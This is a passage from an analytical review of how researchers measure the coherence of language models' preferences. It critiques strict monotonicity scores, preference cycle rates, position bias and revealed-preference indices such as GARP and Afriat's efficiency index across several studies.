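A seven-tier curve has six steps. If each step holds independently with probability p, the whole curve passes with probability p⁶. The table also includes curves with fewer and more tiers, because the number of tiers was a choice.

| Chance that one step holds | 3 tiers | 7 tiers | 13 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
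| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Inverting the formula converts the average strict monotonicity of 59.5% into a rate of about 92% per step. The per-step rate is 96% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning and 68% for GLM-4.5 Base. Under the formula's assumption, saying that four curves in ten are incoherent describes the same data as saying that one step in twelve goes the wrong way.

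The steps aren't independent. If tier 4 gets a win rate that is too high by luck, the step up to it becomes more likely to hold and the step after it less likely. Seven random numbers with no ties pass only 1 time in 5,040, because just one of their 5,040 possible orders is right, whereas six independent coin tosses would give a pass rate of 1 in 64. Differences between curves raise the pass rate instead, because when the failures are concentrated in a few difficult curves, more of the others pass than the formula predicts.

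Ajayi and colleagues scored the head-to-head questions both by the share of correct answers and by the number of ladders on which a model got all 42 right, so these questions allow a check on real answers.

| GPT-5.4 version | Correct answers | Perfect ladders out of 100 | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 95.8% | 24 | 16 |
| Mini | 98.4% | 56 | 51 |
| Standard | 99.0% | 70 | 66 |
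| Nano, reasoning | 98.5% | 64 | 53 |
| Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 79 | 71 |
| Standard, reasoning | 99.4% | 85 | 78 |

Assuming that errors are independent predicts the number of perfect ladders fairly well, but the prediction is slightly too low each time, as expected if errors cluster on certain ladders. Without reasoning, the standard model scores 3.2 percentage points higher than Nano on single answers and 46 points higher on perfect ladders. So the mechanism that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for arithmetic also applies to preference data, and a small difference in accuracy can look like a large gap in coherence.

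Strict monotonicity is still a reasonable definition, because if a model really ranks the tiers, no step should go the wrong way. Ajayi and colleagues call their test "deliberately unforgiving" for that reason. They also have a good argument that some failures are serious. Suppose a model prefers tier 5 to tier 4 when it sees them side by side, but picks tier 4 over the kayak and the kayak over tier 5. These choices form a cycle, which contradicts the model's own ranking. But this argument only covers falls that cross one half. A curve that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 also fails the test, even though the fall creates no cycle of labels.

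### Flat curves and ties

A curve passes if it never falls, so a flat curve passes. This is often correct. When the alternative is an asteroid strike, a coherent model will choose even the worst generator on the ladder every time. But a model without any preferences can also produce flat curves. If it always answers "A", averaging over the two orders gives it a win rate of exactly 0.5 at every tier and a strict monotonicity of 100%. A model that chooses each answer at random with equal probability would score about 0.2%.

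How often win rates tie depends on how the researcher reads the model's answers. For most configurations, Ajayi and colleagues collected written answers at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the choice of words. A model asked the same question ten times will then usually give the same answer each time, so most win rates should be 0, 0.5 or 1, and ties should be common. For GLM-4.5 Base, they instead used the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which almost never tie because they have many decimal places.

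Suppose a model's probabilities of picking the ladder option, from tier 1 to tier 7, are 0.62, 0.71, 0.83, 0.90, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.94, regardless of the order in which the options are presented. These probabilities fail strict monotonicity because of the drop from 0.93 to 0.92, although their isotonic $R^2$ is above 0.999. At temperature 0, the same model would pick the ladder option every time because each probability is above one half, and its flat curve would pass.

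This may explain part of the base model's score of 10.1%, though it is an inference from the design and Ajayi and colleagues do not propose it. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the fully trained model of the same generation, gave written answers and scored 79.5% with reasoning off, yet its isotonic $R^2$ of 0.957 is almost the same as the base model's 0.964. The additional training may also have made its preferences more orderly. Scoring both models by the same method would show how much of the difference remains. The explanation is also uncertain because the significance test needs counts of wins, so the researchers must have converted the base model's probabilities into counts at some stage. If they rounded the probabilities to twentieths before checking for falls, some ties would have returned.

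With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fall, but only 58.0% rise significantly. Therefore at least 22.1% of its curves, over a quarter of those that never fall, have no significant rise and must be flat or nearly flat. The same subtraction gives a minimum of only 0.4% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's average curve as "notably flat across tiers".

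The true share of nearly flat passes is probably higher than this minimum, because the significance test finds trends too easily. It treats the 20 answers per tier as independent, although at temperature 0 they are mostly two answers, one for each order, repeated ten times. If a model picks the ladder option only at tier 7 and only in one order, it has ten wins in 140 answers, and the trend looks highly significant. But effectively only one answer out of 14 has changed, and a single stray answer would fall on tier 7 one time in seven.

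Opus 4.6's curves are probably flat because many of the comparison statements are so much better or worse than the whole ladder that the tier makes no difference. The model can tell the tiers apart, since it picks the better one 98.2% of the time when it sees two together. It passes these comparisons legitimately, but a much less coherent chooser would pass most of them too. If a chooser ignored the tiers and, at each one, picked the ladder's statement in all 20 answers with probability 0.95 and in none otherwise, about 74% of its curves would never fall.

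Differences between topics could have the same cause. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 scores 100% on ladders about life and species and 47% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noisy preferences would cause failures evenly across topics, and that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data. But lopsided comparisons would also produce uneven scores, for instance if models rank the survival of a species above nearly everything else. The samples are also small, with four ladders on life and species and one on religion.

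### Does held-out prediction settle the matter?

Ajayi and colleagues expected the objection that their main score is too strict, and they tested it by prediction. Each ladder has 210 combinations of a tier and a comparison statement. They fitted the following formula to 80% of them and used it to predict the answers on the rest:

$$\Pr(\text{ladder option wins}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha+\beta(t-4)+\gamma_c\bigr).$$

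Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The tier is $t$, the coefficient $\beta$ measures how much a higher tier helps, and $\gamma_c$ adjusts for how hard comparison statement $c$ is to beat. They scored the predictions by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

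The AUC averaged 91.8% with the true tier labels and 66.4% when the labels were shuffled and the formula was fitted again. The true labels gave significantly better predictions for 95.1% of ladder-model combinations. From this, the paper concludes that neither missing preferences nor an overly strict test explains the gap between the scores.

The result rules out missing preferences, since the tiers clearly influence the answers, but it doesn't rule out that the test is too strict. The fitted formula rises or falls steadily with the tier, but it will still predict a curve with small dips very well. If most failures were trivial, AUC would therefore be high and strict monotonicity low, as they are here.

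The prediction test doesn't refute the point about ties either, and its details fit that point rather well. With shuffled labels, AUC is highest for the two configurations of Opus 4.6, at about 76%, which suggests that the comparison statement alone often determines Opus 4.6's answer. The true labels raise AUC by about 20 points both for Opus 4.6 with reasoning (to 96.1%) and for GLM-4.5 Base (from 59.2% to 79.4%). Knowing the tier therefore improves prediction about equally for the models at the top and bottom of the strict ranking, although the gain is more impressive for Opus 4.6, which had less room for improvement. The share of ladders with a significant gain is lower for Opus 4.6 with reasoning (85%) than for GLM-4.5 Base (99%), the reverse of their order in the strict ranking.

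The size of the falls would be more direct evidence. Ajayi and colleagues define two further scores that would help, but publish no values for either. One measures how often random resampling of the answers produces a curve without falls, and the other counts only falls too large to be sampling noise. Strict monotonicity for the curves that aren't flat would also be informative.

### Size, reasoning and distillation

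The study does not plot coherence against a measure of capability. Its argument against coherence emerging with scale comes mostly from three sizes of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and standard). Strict monotonicity is 25.3% for Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the standard model. With reasoning, the three models rank the same way, at 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Ministral with 3 billion, score about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 does with reasoning.

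Compounding can't reverse an order, so it doesn't explain why Mini scores higher than the standard model. Extra ties in the standard model's curves don't explain it either, because they would have raised its score. Isotonic $R^2$ also favours Mini, with and without reasoning, but this is weaker support than it seems because $R^2$ divides by the curve's own variance. If a model wins every answer except one in the middle tier, the isotonic $R^2$ of that curve is only about 0.13. So if the standard model had flatter curves with an occasional stray answer, it would score lower than Mini on both measures.

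Head-to-head accuracy, however, rises with size in both modes, as does the number of perfect ladders. Within GPT-5.4, then, coherence rises with size if it means ranking the tiers correctly when they appear together, but not if it means keeping to that ranking when the tiers are compared with outside statements. The head-to-head result may overstate how well the larger versions of GPT-5.4 rank tiers, because GPT-5.5 chose the ladders by how well it could rank them itself, and a closely related model may find the same ladders easy. Three sizes from one developer are a narrow basis for a general claim in either direction.

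Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, may itself make the smaller model more coherent. This would fit Mini's lead over the standard model, but it fits Nano less well, since Nano is smaller still and has the lowest strict monotonicity of the three. A proper test would compare a distilled model with one of the same size trained without a larger model to imitate.

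Reasoning makes a clearer difference, raising strict monotonicity by 33 points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the standard model. Converted to single steps, the gains are about 12 points for Nano and 5 for each of the others, so the weakest model still gains most. But reasoning also lowers the share of significant trends by 9 to 12 points at every size. Flatter curves would produce both changes, which suggests that ties account for some of the improvement. They probably don't account for all of it, because isotonic $R^2$ and head-to-head accuracy also improve at every size.

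In the other three models tested both ways, strict monotonicity rises slightly for two and falls by 9 points for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offers some independent support for a benefit from reasoning. It tested models on questionnaires about the axioms of rational choice and found that those with thinking enabled complied more consistently.

### The economists' version of the problem

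Economists have long had a pass-or-fail test of coherence and a graded alternative to it. In a typical experiment, someone gets 100 points to divide between two goods at given prices, then repeats the task at other prices. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she has *revealed* that she prefers the one she bought. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any chain of such preferences that leads back to its starting point if at least one rejected bundle in the chain cost less than the bundle she chose over it. Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

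Suppose good A costs 1 point and good B costs 2, and she buys 20 of A and 40 of B. The prices then swap, and she buys 40 of A and 20 of B. In each round she spends 100 points, mostly on the more expensive good, although the other round's bundle would have cost 80. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

It would also fail if she had bought 33 of A and 33.5 of B, and then the reverse. The other bundle would now have cost 99.5 points, so the inconsistency is tiny. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* separates the two cases. It counts a bundle $x_i$, bought at prices $p_i$, as preferred to $x_j$ only if

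$$p_i\cdot x_j \le e\,(p_i\cdot x_i),$$

where the dot means the total cost of a bundle at those prices. The index is the largest $e$ between 0 and 1 at which no violation remains. (Strictly it is the upper limit of such values.) For the first shopper it is 0.8, and for the second 0.995. Roughly speaking, they could have done as well with 20% and 0.5% less money.

The two measures can differ widely in data on people. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among bundles of three goods. Only 20 people, or 13%, satisfied GARP, but the average efficiency index across all 154 was 0.870.

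As with the ladders, the pass rate depends on how many comparisons have to come out right. In an example from *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026), a random chooser facing two budgets and two goods passes GARP 82% of the time. Each added budget creates more ways to fail. The paper's formula gives one possible cycle among two budgets, 84 among five and over a million among ten, though with only two goods it is enough to check pairs of budgets. Adding goods makes the test easier to pass. With a third good, the random chooser in the example passes about 95% of the time, and if the number of budgets stays fixed, the pass rate approaches 100% as goods are added.

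Allowing a few errors doesn't necessarily make such a test easy to pass. In simulations from *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choosers passed each of four pairwise checks 6 to 9% of the time and all four 0.05% of the time. The rate for passing all four rose to 0.4% with one error allowed and 1.4% with two. A researcher could likewise allow one fall per ladder curve and still have a demanding test, provided the curves weren't flat.

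### GARP and the efficiency index for language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to try this on a language model. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 25 budgets in each of four domains, and repeated each set 100 times. On these budgets, 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed GARP, so a model choosing at random was unlikely to pass.

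| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs passing GARP, out of 100 | GPT-3.5 average index | Human average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The pass rate is 14 points lower for social choices than for risk choices, while the index is 0.001 lower. The 19 social runs that failed must have had an average index of about 0.98, so the violations were slight. The study covers a single model, so it can't show a trend, despite the word "emergence" in its title.

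The graded index was unstable, however. When Chen and colleagues wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", the averages dropped to between 0.70 and 0.90, although the budgets were identical. When GPT had to pick from 11 fixed options instead of choosing freely, the averages dropped to between 0.78 and 0.91. The researchers suspect that GPT defaulted to the first or last option, a position bias. These drops are much larger than the original gaps between GPT and people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that results of such tests on language models depend on the prompt, model, version and domain.

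In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) tested 39 models on five moral questions, such as whether it's acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 sets of answers that satisfied a constraint like a budget. Seror rejected the strict pass-or-fail test because the 100 options were selected at random and might not include the set a consistent model would want. He instead compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options.

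Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of their random counterparts. They include a version of GPT-4 and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, but also Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion, so there is no obvious relationship with size. The small model may have passed by luck, since about two of 39 random choosers would. The 95% threshold is another cut-off, so a graph of which models pass would hide how close the others came.

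The design handles position bias well. Several of Seror's models always chose "Option 1". Because the options were in random order, this amounted to choosing at random and earned no credit. In the ladder study, by contrast, a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score.

Replacing GARP with the index doesn't remove every problem with ties or flat results. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one, the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails. The index also depends on the budgets, so values from different experiments aren't directly comparable. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) gives an example in which a consumer's preferences become less stable while the index improves.

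Economists have a way to check whether passing a coherence test is informative, and researchers could adapt it to the ladders. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes an index, for people who pass GARP, of the smallest change to their budgets that would produce a violation. If a small change is enough, the test was sensitive and passing it was informative. For a flat ladder curve, the equivalent would be how much better or worse the comparison statement would have to be before the tier affected the model's choice.

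## Why the rate of preference cycles falls when choices become more decisive

Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. both find fewer preference cycles in more capable models. A language model's answers are partly random, and this randomness produces cycles, which look like incoherence, even when a single ranking underlies the answers. The cycle rate can therefore fall because preferences become better ordered or because answers become less random.

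### Cycles from a chooser with one fixed ranking

Suppose a researcher asks about each pair among three options, A, B and C, once. Write $p(AB)$ for the probability that the chooser picks A over B. A cycle can run in either of two directions, so if the answers are independent its probability is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p(AB)\,p(BC)\,p(CA) + p(BA)\,p(CB)\,p(AC).$$

For coin tosses this is 1/8 + 1/8, or one quarter.

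Suppose the chooser now has a true ranking, A over B over C, with each option worth $d$ more than the next. It follows the *Bradley–Terry rule*, picking one option over another with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})=1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$, where the gap is the first option's value minus the second's. Then $p(AB)$ and $p(BC)$ are $\sigma(d)$, and $p(AC)$ is $\sigma(2d)$. With $d=1$, these are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. Each direction of the cycle has a probability of 0.064, so the total probability of a cycle is 0.127.

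| Spacing $d$ | Neighbours: better option wins | A beats C | Decisiveness | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.28 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.41 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.47 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.49 | 0.00065 |

The ranking is the same in every row below the first. The cycle rate falls from about one triple in 8 at $d=1$ to one in 1,500 at $d=4$ entirely because the chooser follows that ranking more reliably.

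A cycle rate of 2% or 3% still rules out the "random arrangements" that Mazeika and colleagues worried about. If a coin toss settled once and for all which option a chooser favours in each pair, the chooser would have no ranking, and its cycle rate would average 25% however decisive it was. If a chooser favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.9, the rate for that triple is 73%. A difference between two rates well below 25% is ambiguous, because the model with fewer cycles may have exactly the same ranking as the other.

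### How many answers stand behind each label

The cycle rate also depends on how many times the researcher asks about each pair. If the chooser with $d=1$ answers three times per pair and the majority answer becomes the label, the better of two neighbours wins 82% of the time instead of 73%, and the cycle rate drops from 0.127 to 0.057. With 19 answers per pair it drops to 0.00025, about 1/500 of the single-answer rate. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, the rate is zero for any $d$ above zero.

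A single study usually collects the same number of answers per pair from every model, so that number can't create a trend across models by itself, but it can change where the trend is steepest. A chooser with $d=0.5$ produces cycles in 21% of triples when each pair gets one answer, and in 3% when the majority of 19 answers decides each pair. With more answers, the steep fall in the cycle rate happens among less decisive models, much as a longer answer moved the steep part of the exact-match curve in the arithmetic example.

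Anyone comparing cycle rates across studies therefore needs to know how each study computed them. It is unclear how Mazeika and colleagues turned their 20 answers per pair into cycles. Their preprint describes drawing triples of outcomes at random and refers readers to an appendix for the rest, but that appendix covers robustness checks.

The published cycle rate for a random chooser, about a third, is too high for one strict label per pair, so the measure may count some ties as failures. With majority labels from 20 coin tosses, about 18% of pairs tie at ten each, and the cycle rate would be only 14% if ties couldn't be part of a cycle. If a tie also counts as a failure whenever the other two labels form a chain (A beats B, B beats C, and A and C are level), the random chooser fails on 32% of triples, close to the published figure.

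If this reconstruction is right, the score partly counts ties, so becoming more decisive would also improve a model's score.

### One answer per pair in the revealed-preference study

The 20 models in the study by Wang and colleagues had to pick one of two tasks and then carry it out. One experiment used questions like those people post on Quora, with 20 questions in each of ten categories, such as relationship advice and troubleshooting. The researchers sorted the questions into 20 groups with one question per category and compared every pair within each group, for a total of 900 pairs. The other experiment used 180 work tasks from nine industries, taken from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and formed 720 pairs in the same way.

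The capability measure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which in this set ranges from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Quora questions, the correlation between this index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67.

The paper doesn't state how many times the models answered each pair. It says that each model "saw all" 900 pairs, with the order of the options randomised on each trial, which suggests one answer per pair. The margins of error on its position-bias estimates, if they are standard errors, are also about as wide as 900 answers would give. All models ran at temperature 1, so their answers were partly random. If each model answered each pair once, the formula above applies directly, and a model choosing at random would have a cycle rate of 25%.

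Preference strength, the study's version of decisiveness, also rose with capability (correlation 0.51 on the Quora questions). This mostly repeats the earlier evidence, because the study had only one answer per pair. A single answer can't reveal a win probability, so Wang and colleagues estimated the probabilities by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers together.

To see why the two scores overlap, take one group of ten questions, which contains 120 triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one question beats both of the others. A question with $s$ wins beats both of the others in $s(s-1)/2$ triples, so the number of cycles is

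$$120 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}.$$

The number of cycles therefore depends only on how many wins each question has. If the wins are spread as widely as possible, from 9 down to 0, there are no cycles. Apart from its correction for position bias, the Bradley–Terry fit also uses only these totals. A chooser that follows one ranking unreliably can produce the same data as a chooser that always gives the same answers but has a few cycles among them, and both will seem to have weaker preferences. A researcher has to repeat the same comparisons to tell them apart.

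### How position bias imitates coin tosses

Suppose a model always answers "A". If the researcher shuffles the two options before each question and asks about each pair only once, the shuffle determines which option wins. The recorded preferences are then random, so on average a quarter of the triples are cycles.

Wang and colleagues measured each model's position bias in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a difference of 400 means odds of ten to one. With a bias of 200, a model picks the favoured position about 76% of the time when the options are equally good. For the chooser with $d=1$, this bias raises the cycle rate from 12.7% to 16.4%. The largest bias in the study was 964 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on the work tasks, where the odds favoured the first option by 257 to one. With that bias, the same chooser would produce cycles in 25% of triples, and its ranking would be almost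 undetectable.

Wang and colleagues corrected for position bias in their measure of strength but not in the cycle rate. As a check, they recomputed the cycle rate's correlation with capability after removing all models with a bias of at least 200 points. In the table, Spearman's correlation uses only the models' ranks, while Pearson's also uses how far apart their values are.

| Data | Models | Pearson | Spearman |
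|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 ($p<0.01$) | −0.65 ($p<0.01$) |
| Quora, without strong bias | 14 | −0.60 ($p=0.02$) | −0.43 ($p=0.13$) |
| GDPval, without strong bias | 13 | −0.25 ($p=0.42$) | −0.22 ($p=0.48$) |

The trend weakens a little on the Quora questions and mostly disappears on the GDPval work tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few weak models with strong biases may have inflated the GDPval trend.

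These results don't show that the trend is absent. A correlation of −0.25 among 13 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35. The exclusions also removed five of the eight weakest models from the GDPval comparison, and a narrower range of capability tends to weaken a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all models included. They think it doesn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent values, because "they are incoherent either way". This is reasonable as a description of behaviour, since a user who gets a different choice after swapping the order of two options has good grounds for calling the model inconsistent.

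If stronger models produce fewer cycles because they pay less attention to the order of the options, the trend doesn't show that their values have become any better ordered. A model that always answered "A" would have a cycle rate of 25% on Wang and colleagues' score, while Mazeika and colleagues would count it as indifferent and therefore perfectly coherent.

Models that reason before answering also showed less bias. Their average was 94 points on the Quora questions and 101 on the work tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for the other models. The six weakest models in the study all answered without reasoning, while the six strongest all used it at least some of the time. Part of the apparent effect of capability may therefore be an effect of reasoning, which developers can switch on or off in many models.

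A model's position bias can also change from one set of questions to another, so a correction estimated on one set may be wrong for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points on the Quora questions and the first option by 196 points on the work tasks. DeepSeek V3 had a bias of 374 points on the Quora questions and almost none on the work tasks.

### A graded score for broken orderings

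*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, uses a score based on *strong stochastic transitivity*, the rule about win rates from the first section. More decisive choices don't improve this score in the same way.

The chooser in the first table obeys this rule at every spacing. With $d=1$, A beats C 88% of the time, more than the 73% for A over B and B over C. A chooser breaks the rule if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 70% of the time. All three majorities agree with one ranking, but the win rate of A over C is 20 points below the minimum the rule allows. With one answer per pair, this chooser's cycle rate is 25%, exactly the rate from choosing by coin toss.

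Chawla and colleagues first order the options by their average win rate. For each triple $i$, $j$, $k$ in that order, the deficit is

$$\max\bigl\{\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})-p_{ik},\ 0\bigr\},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the observed win rate of $i$ over $j$. The score is the average deficit over all triples. It keeps the size of each violation, so a shortfall of one point counts for a twentieth of a shortfall of 20 points.

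Observed win rates bounce around, so some deficits will appear by luck. The null model estimates how many:

1. For each pair, take the difference between the two options' average win rates.
2. Fit a curve that turns this difference into a win probability. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls, and a difference of zero must give one half.
3. Simulate the whole experiment 1,000 times with these probabilities and as many answers per pair as the model gave.
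4. Compare the real deficit with the simulated ones.

Seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models received every pair in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the deficit was significantly larger than under the null model. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

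The next table shows how far the average deficit exceeded the level expected by chance, in percentage points. The researchers computed this excess separately for each combination of wording and order, and the table shows the medians.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
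| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The smallest model has the largest excess on every task, and Gemma 4 does better than the smaller and older Gemma 3 on all four. This hints that coherence improves with capability even on a score that doesn't simply reward decisiveness. But Qwen 3.6 does much worse than its predecessor on the moral dilemmas, and there are only seven models. Chawla and colleagues also don't compare the deficits with any capability measure. The score still depends partly on decisiveness, because small shortfalls have little room to appear when nearly every win rate is close to 0 or 1.

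### What the noise test can and cannot exclude

Separating the two orders may let position bias create violations, although it was meant to show that position bias doesn't explain them. In one subset, the item with the lower number on the researchers' list always comes first, and in the other it always comes second. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 0.75 and 1.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and that coming first adds 1 to an item's value. When the lower number always comes first, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.56, item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.56, and item 3 beats item 1 with probability 0.62. The majority choices form a cycle even though the chooser has one ranking and a constant bias.

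Averaging over both orders removes this problem if the bias is constant, so the pooled test is the better evidence. It found violations in nearly all cases. Position bias also can't easily explain the results for cities. The researchers numbered the cities by population, so for a model that knows the populations, a bias would reinforce the right ranking in half of the subsets, but the excess was positive in every subset.

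The labelling of the options is a more serious gap. To avoid a bias towards "A" or "B", the researchers labelled each pair with two random letters. According to the published procedure, however, they drew the letters once per pair and kept them for all wordings and both orders. If a model favours some letters, the same item in the pair therefore gets an advantage in every answer. This advantage varies from pair to pair, so it disrupts the ordering of the items, and repeating the questions doesn't average it out. The paper describes a check for this but doesn't report carrying one out.

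Some of the violations must have another source, because random letters wouldn't produce more violations for one city than for others. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treats Denver as one of the three largest American cities, and 14% of the triples that include Denver break the rule, compared with 6% of all triples.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several rankings, each coherent by itself. Suppose a chooser follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It then prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. If it picks a ranking afresh for every question, its cycle rate is 33%, compared with 25% for coin tosses. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted unseen pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking in most cases, and the improvement was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Several rankings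 fit best for some language models and one for others. For Gemma 4, one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks.

The null model assumes that noise has the same distribution for every item, so a test against it doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model, in which variances can differ between items. Suppose B has a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0, both with a variance of 0.1, while A has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 4. Then B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 71% of the time, 28 points less, despite its higher mean. A test of this broader kind of noise has to allow any distribution.

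### Reading the probabilities directly

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's answers, and asked which was morally worse. The models had to answer "1" or "2", and the researchers avoided sampling noise by reading the probability of each number directly from the model. Probabilities read this way come before any reasoning, so all five models answered without it.

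The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities. Each set faced three tests:

- The *majority test* asks whether a single ranking agrees with the more probable answer for every pair.
- The *high-certainty test* also requires a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair.
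- The *mixture test* asks whether the probabilities could come from switching between rankings in any proportions.

The last column of the table adds up the violating triples that Wasson and colleagues list for the majority test.

| Model | Majority (of 12) | High certainty (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Triples in a cycle (of 420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
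| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

DeepSeek's results show that a real model can have a consistent ranking without choosing decisively. Nine of its 12 sets fit a single ranking, but none does so with high certainty. Sampling one answer per pair would have produced cycles in some of those nine sets, and a researcher who saw only the cycles might have concluded that the model had no ranking. The chooser from the first table also passes the majority test and fails the high-certainty test at $d=1$ and $d=2$.

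The majority results also depend on the unit of counting. Of the 60 sets, 40% fail, but only 1.9% of the triples are cycles. A set fails if any of its 35 triples is a cycle, and 15 of the 24 failing sets contain only one. Strict monotonicity was so demanding for the same reason, and in both cases the results look much better when comparisons are counted individually. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples and pass the majority test about once in 400 attempts.

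The mixture test covers the kind of noise that the null model of Chawla and colleagues leaves out. For any three options, it requires that

$$p(AB)+p(BC)-p(AC)\le 1.$$

The chooser with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 fails the condition, because the sum is 1.1. Every model in which options have randomly varying values satisfies it, including a Thurstonian model with a different variance for each outcome. So no Thurstonian model can exactly reproduce the probabilities in the 47 sets that failed. But the test counts small violations the same as large ones, so a fitted utility function might still predict most choices well.

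The tests treated the two orders of presentation as separate sets, which again lets position bias affect the results. For Llama, Gemini and Grok, both orders gave a ranking at five levels of severity, and each time one ranking was nearly the reverse of the other. A model that always answered "1" could pass all three tests in both orders, with opposite rankings, if the researchers listed the seven kinds of wrong in a consistent sequence. Always answering "1" can't fully explain these results, because the rankings also change with severity, but passing in one order is still weak evidence that a model ranks the wrongs by their content.

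When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test, with nearly identical rankings that put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its average even though it had failed on all 12 sets. They call this an artefact of averaging and say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. But in their table, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

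Averaging sets that pass the mixture test always gives a set that passes, and averaging sets that fail may give one too, so averaging can only help a model on that test. But seven items can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so four models are unlikely to produce almost the same ranking by chance. The averages probably contain a shared response to the descriptions, though it may be a response to severity, because human raters judged the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts at every level.

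Averaging over the two orders is also easier to defend than averaging over different descriptions, because it cancels a bias that has nothing to do with the question. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so we can't tell from their result which one produced the ranking.

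## How well a utility function fits, and the effect of counting choices as right or wrong

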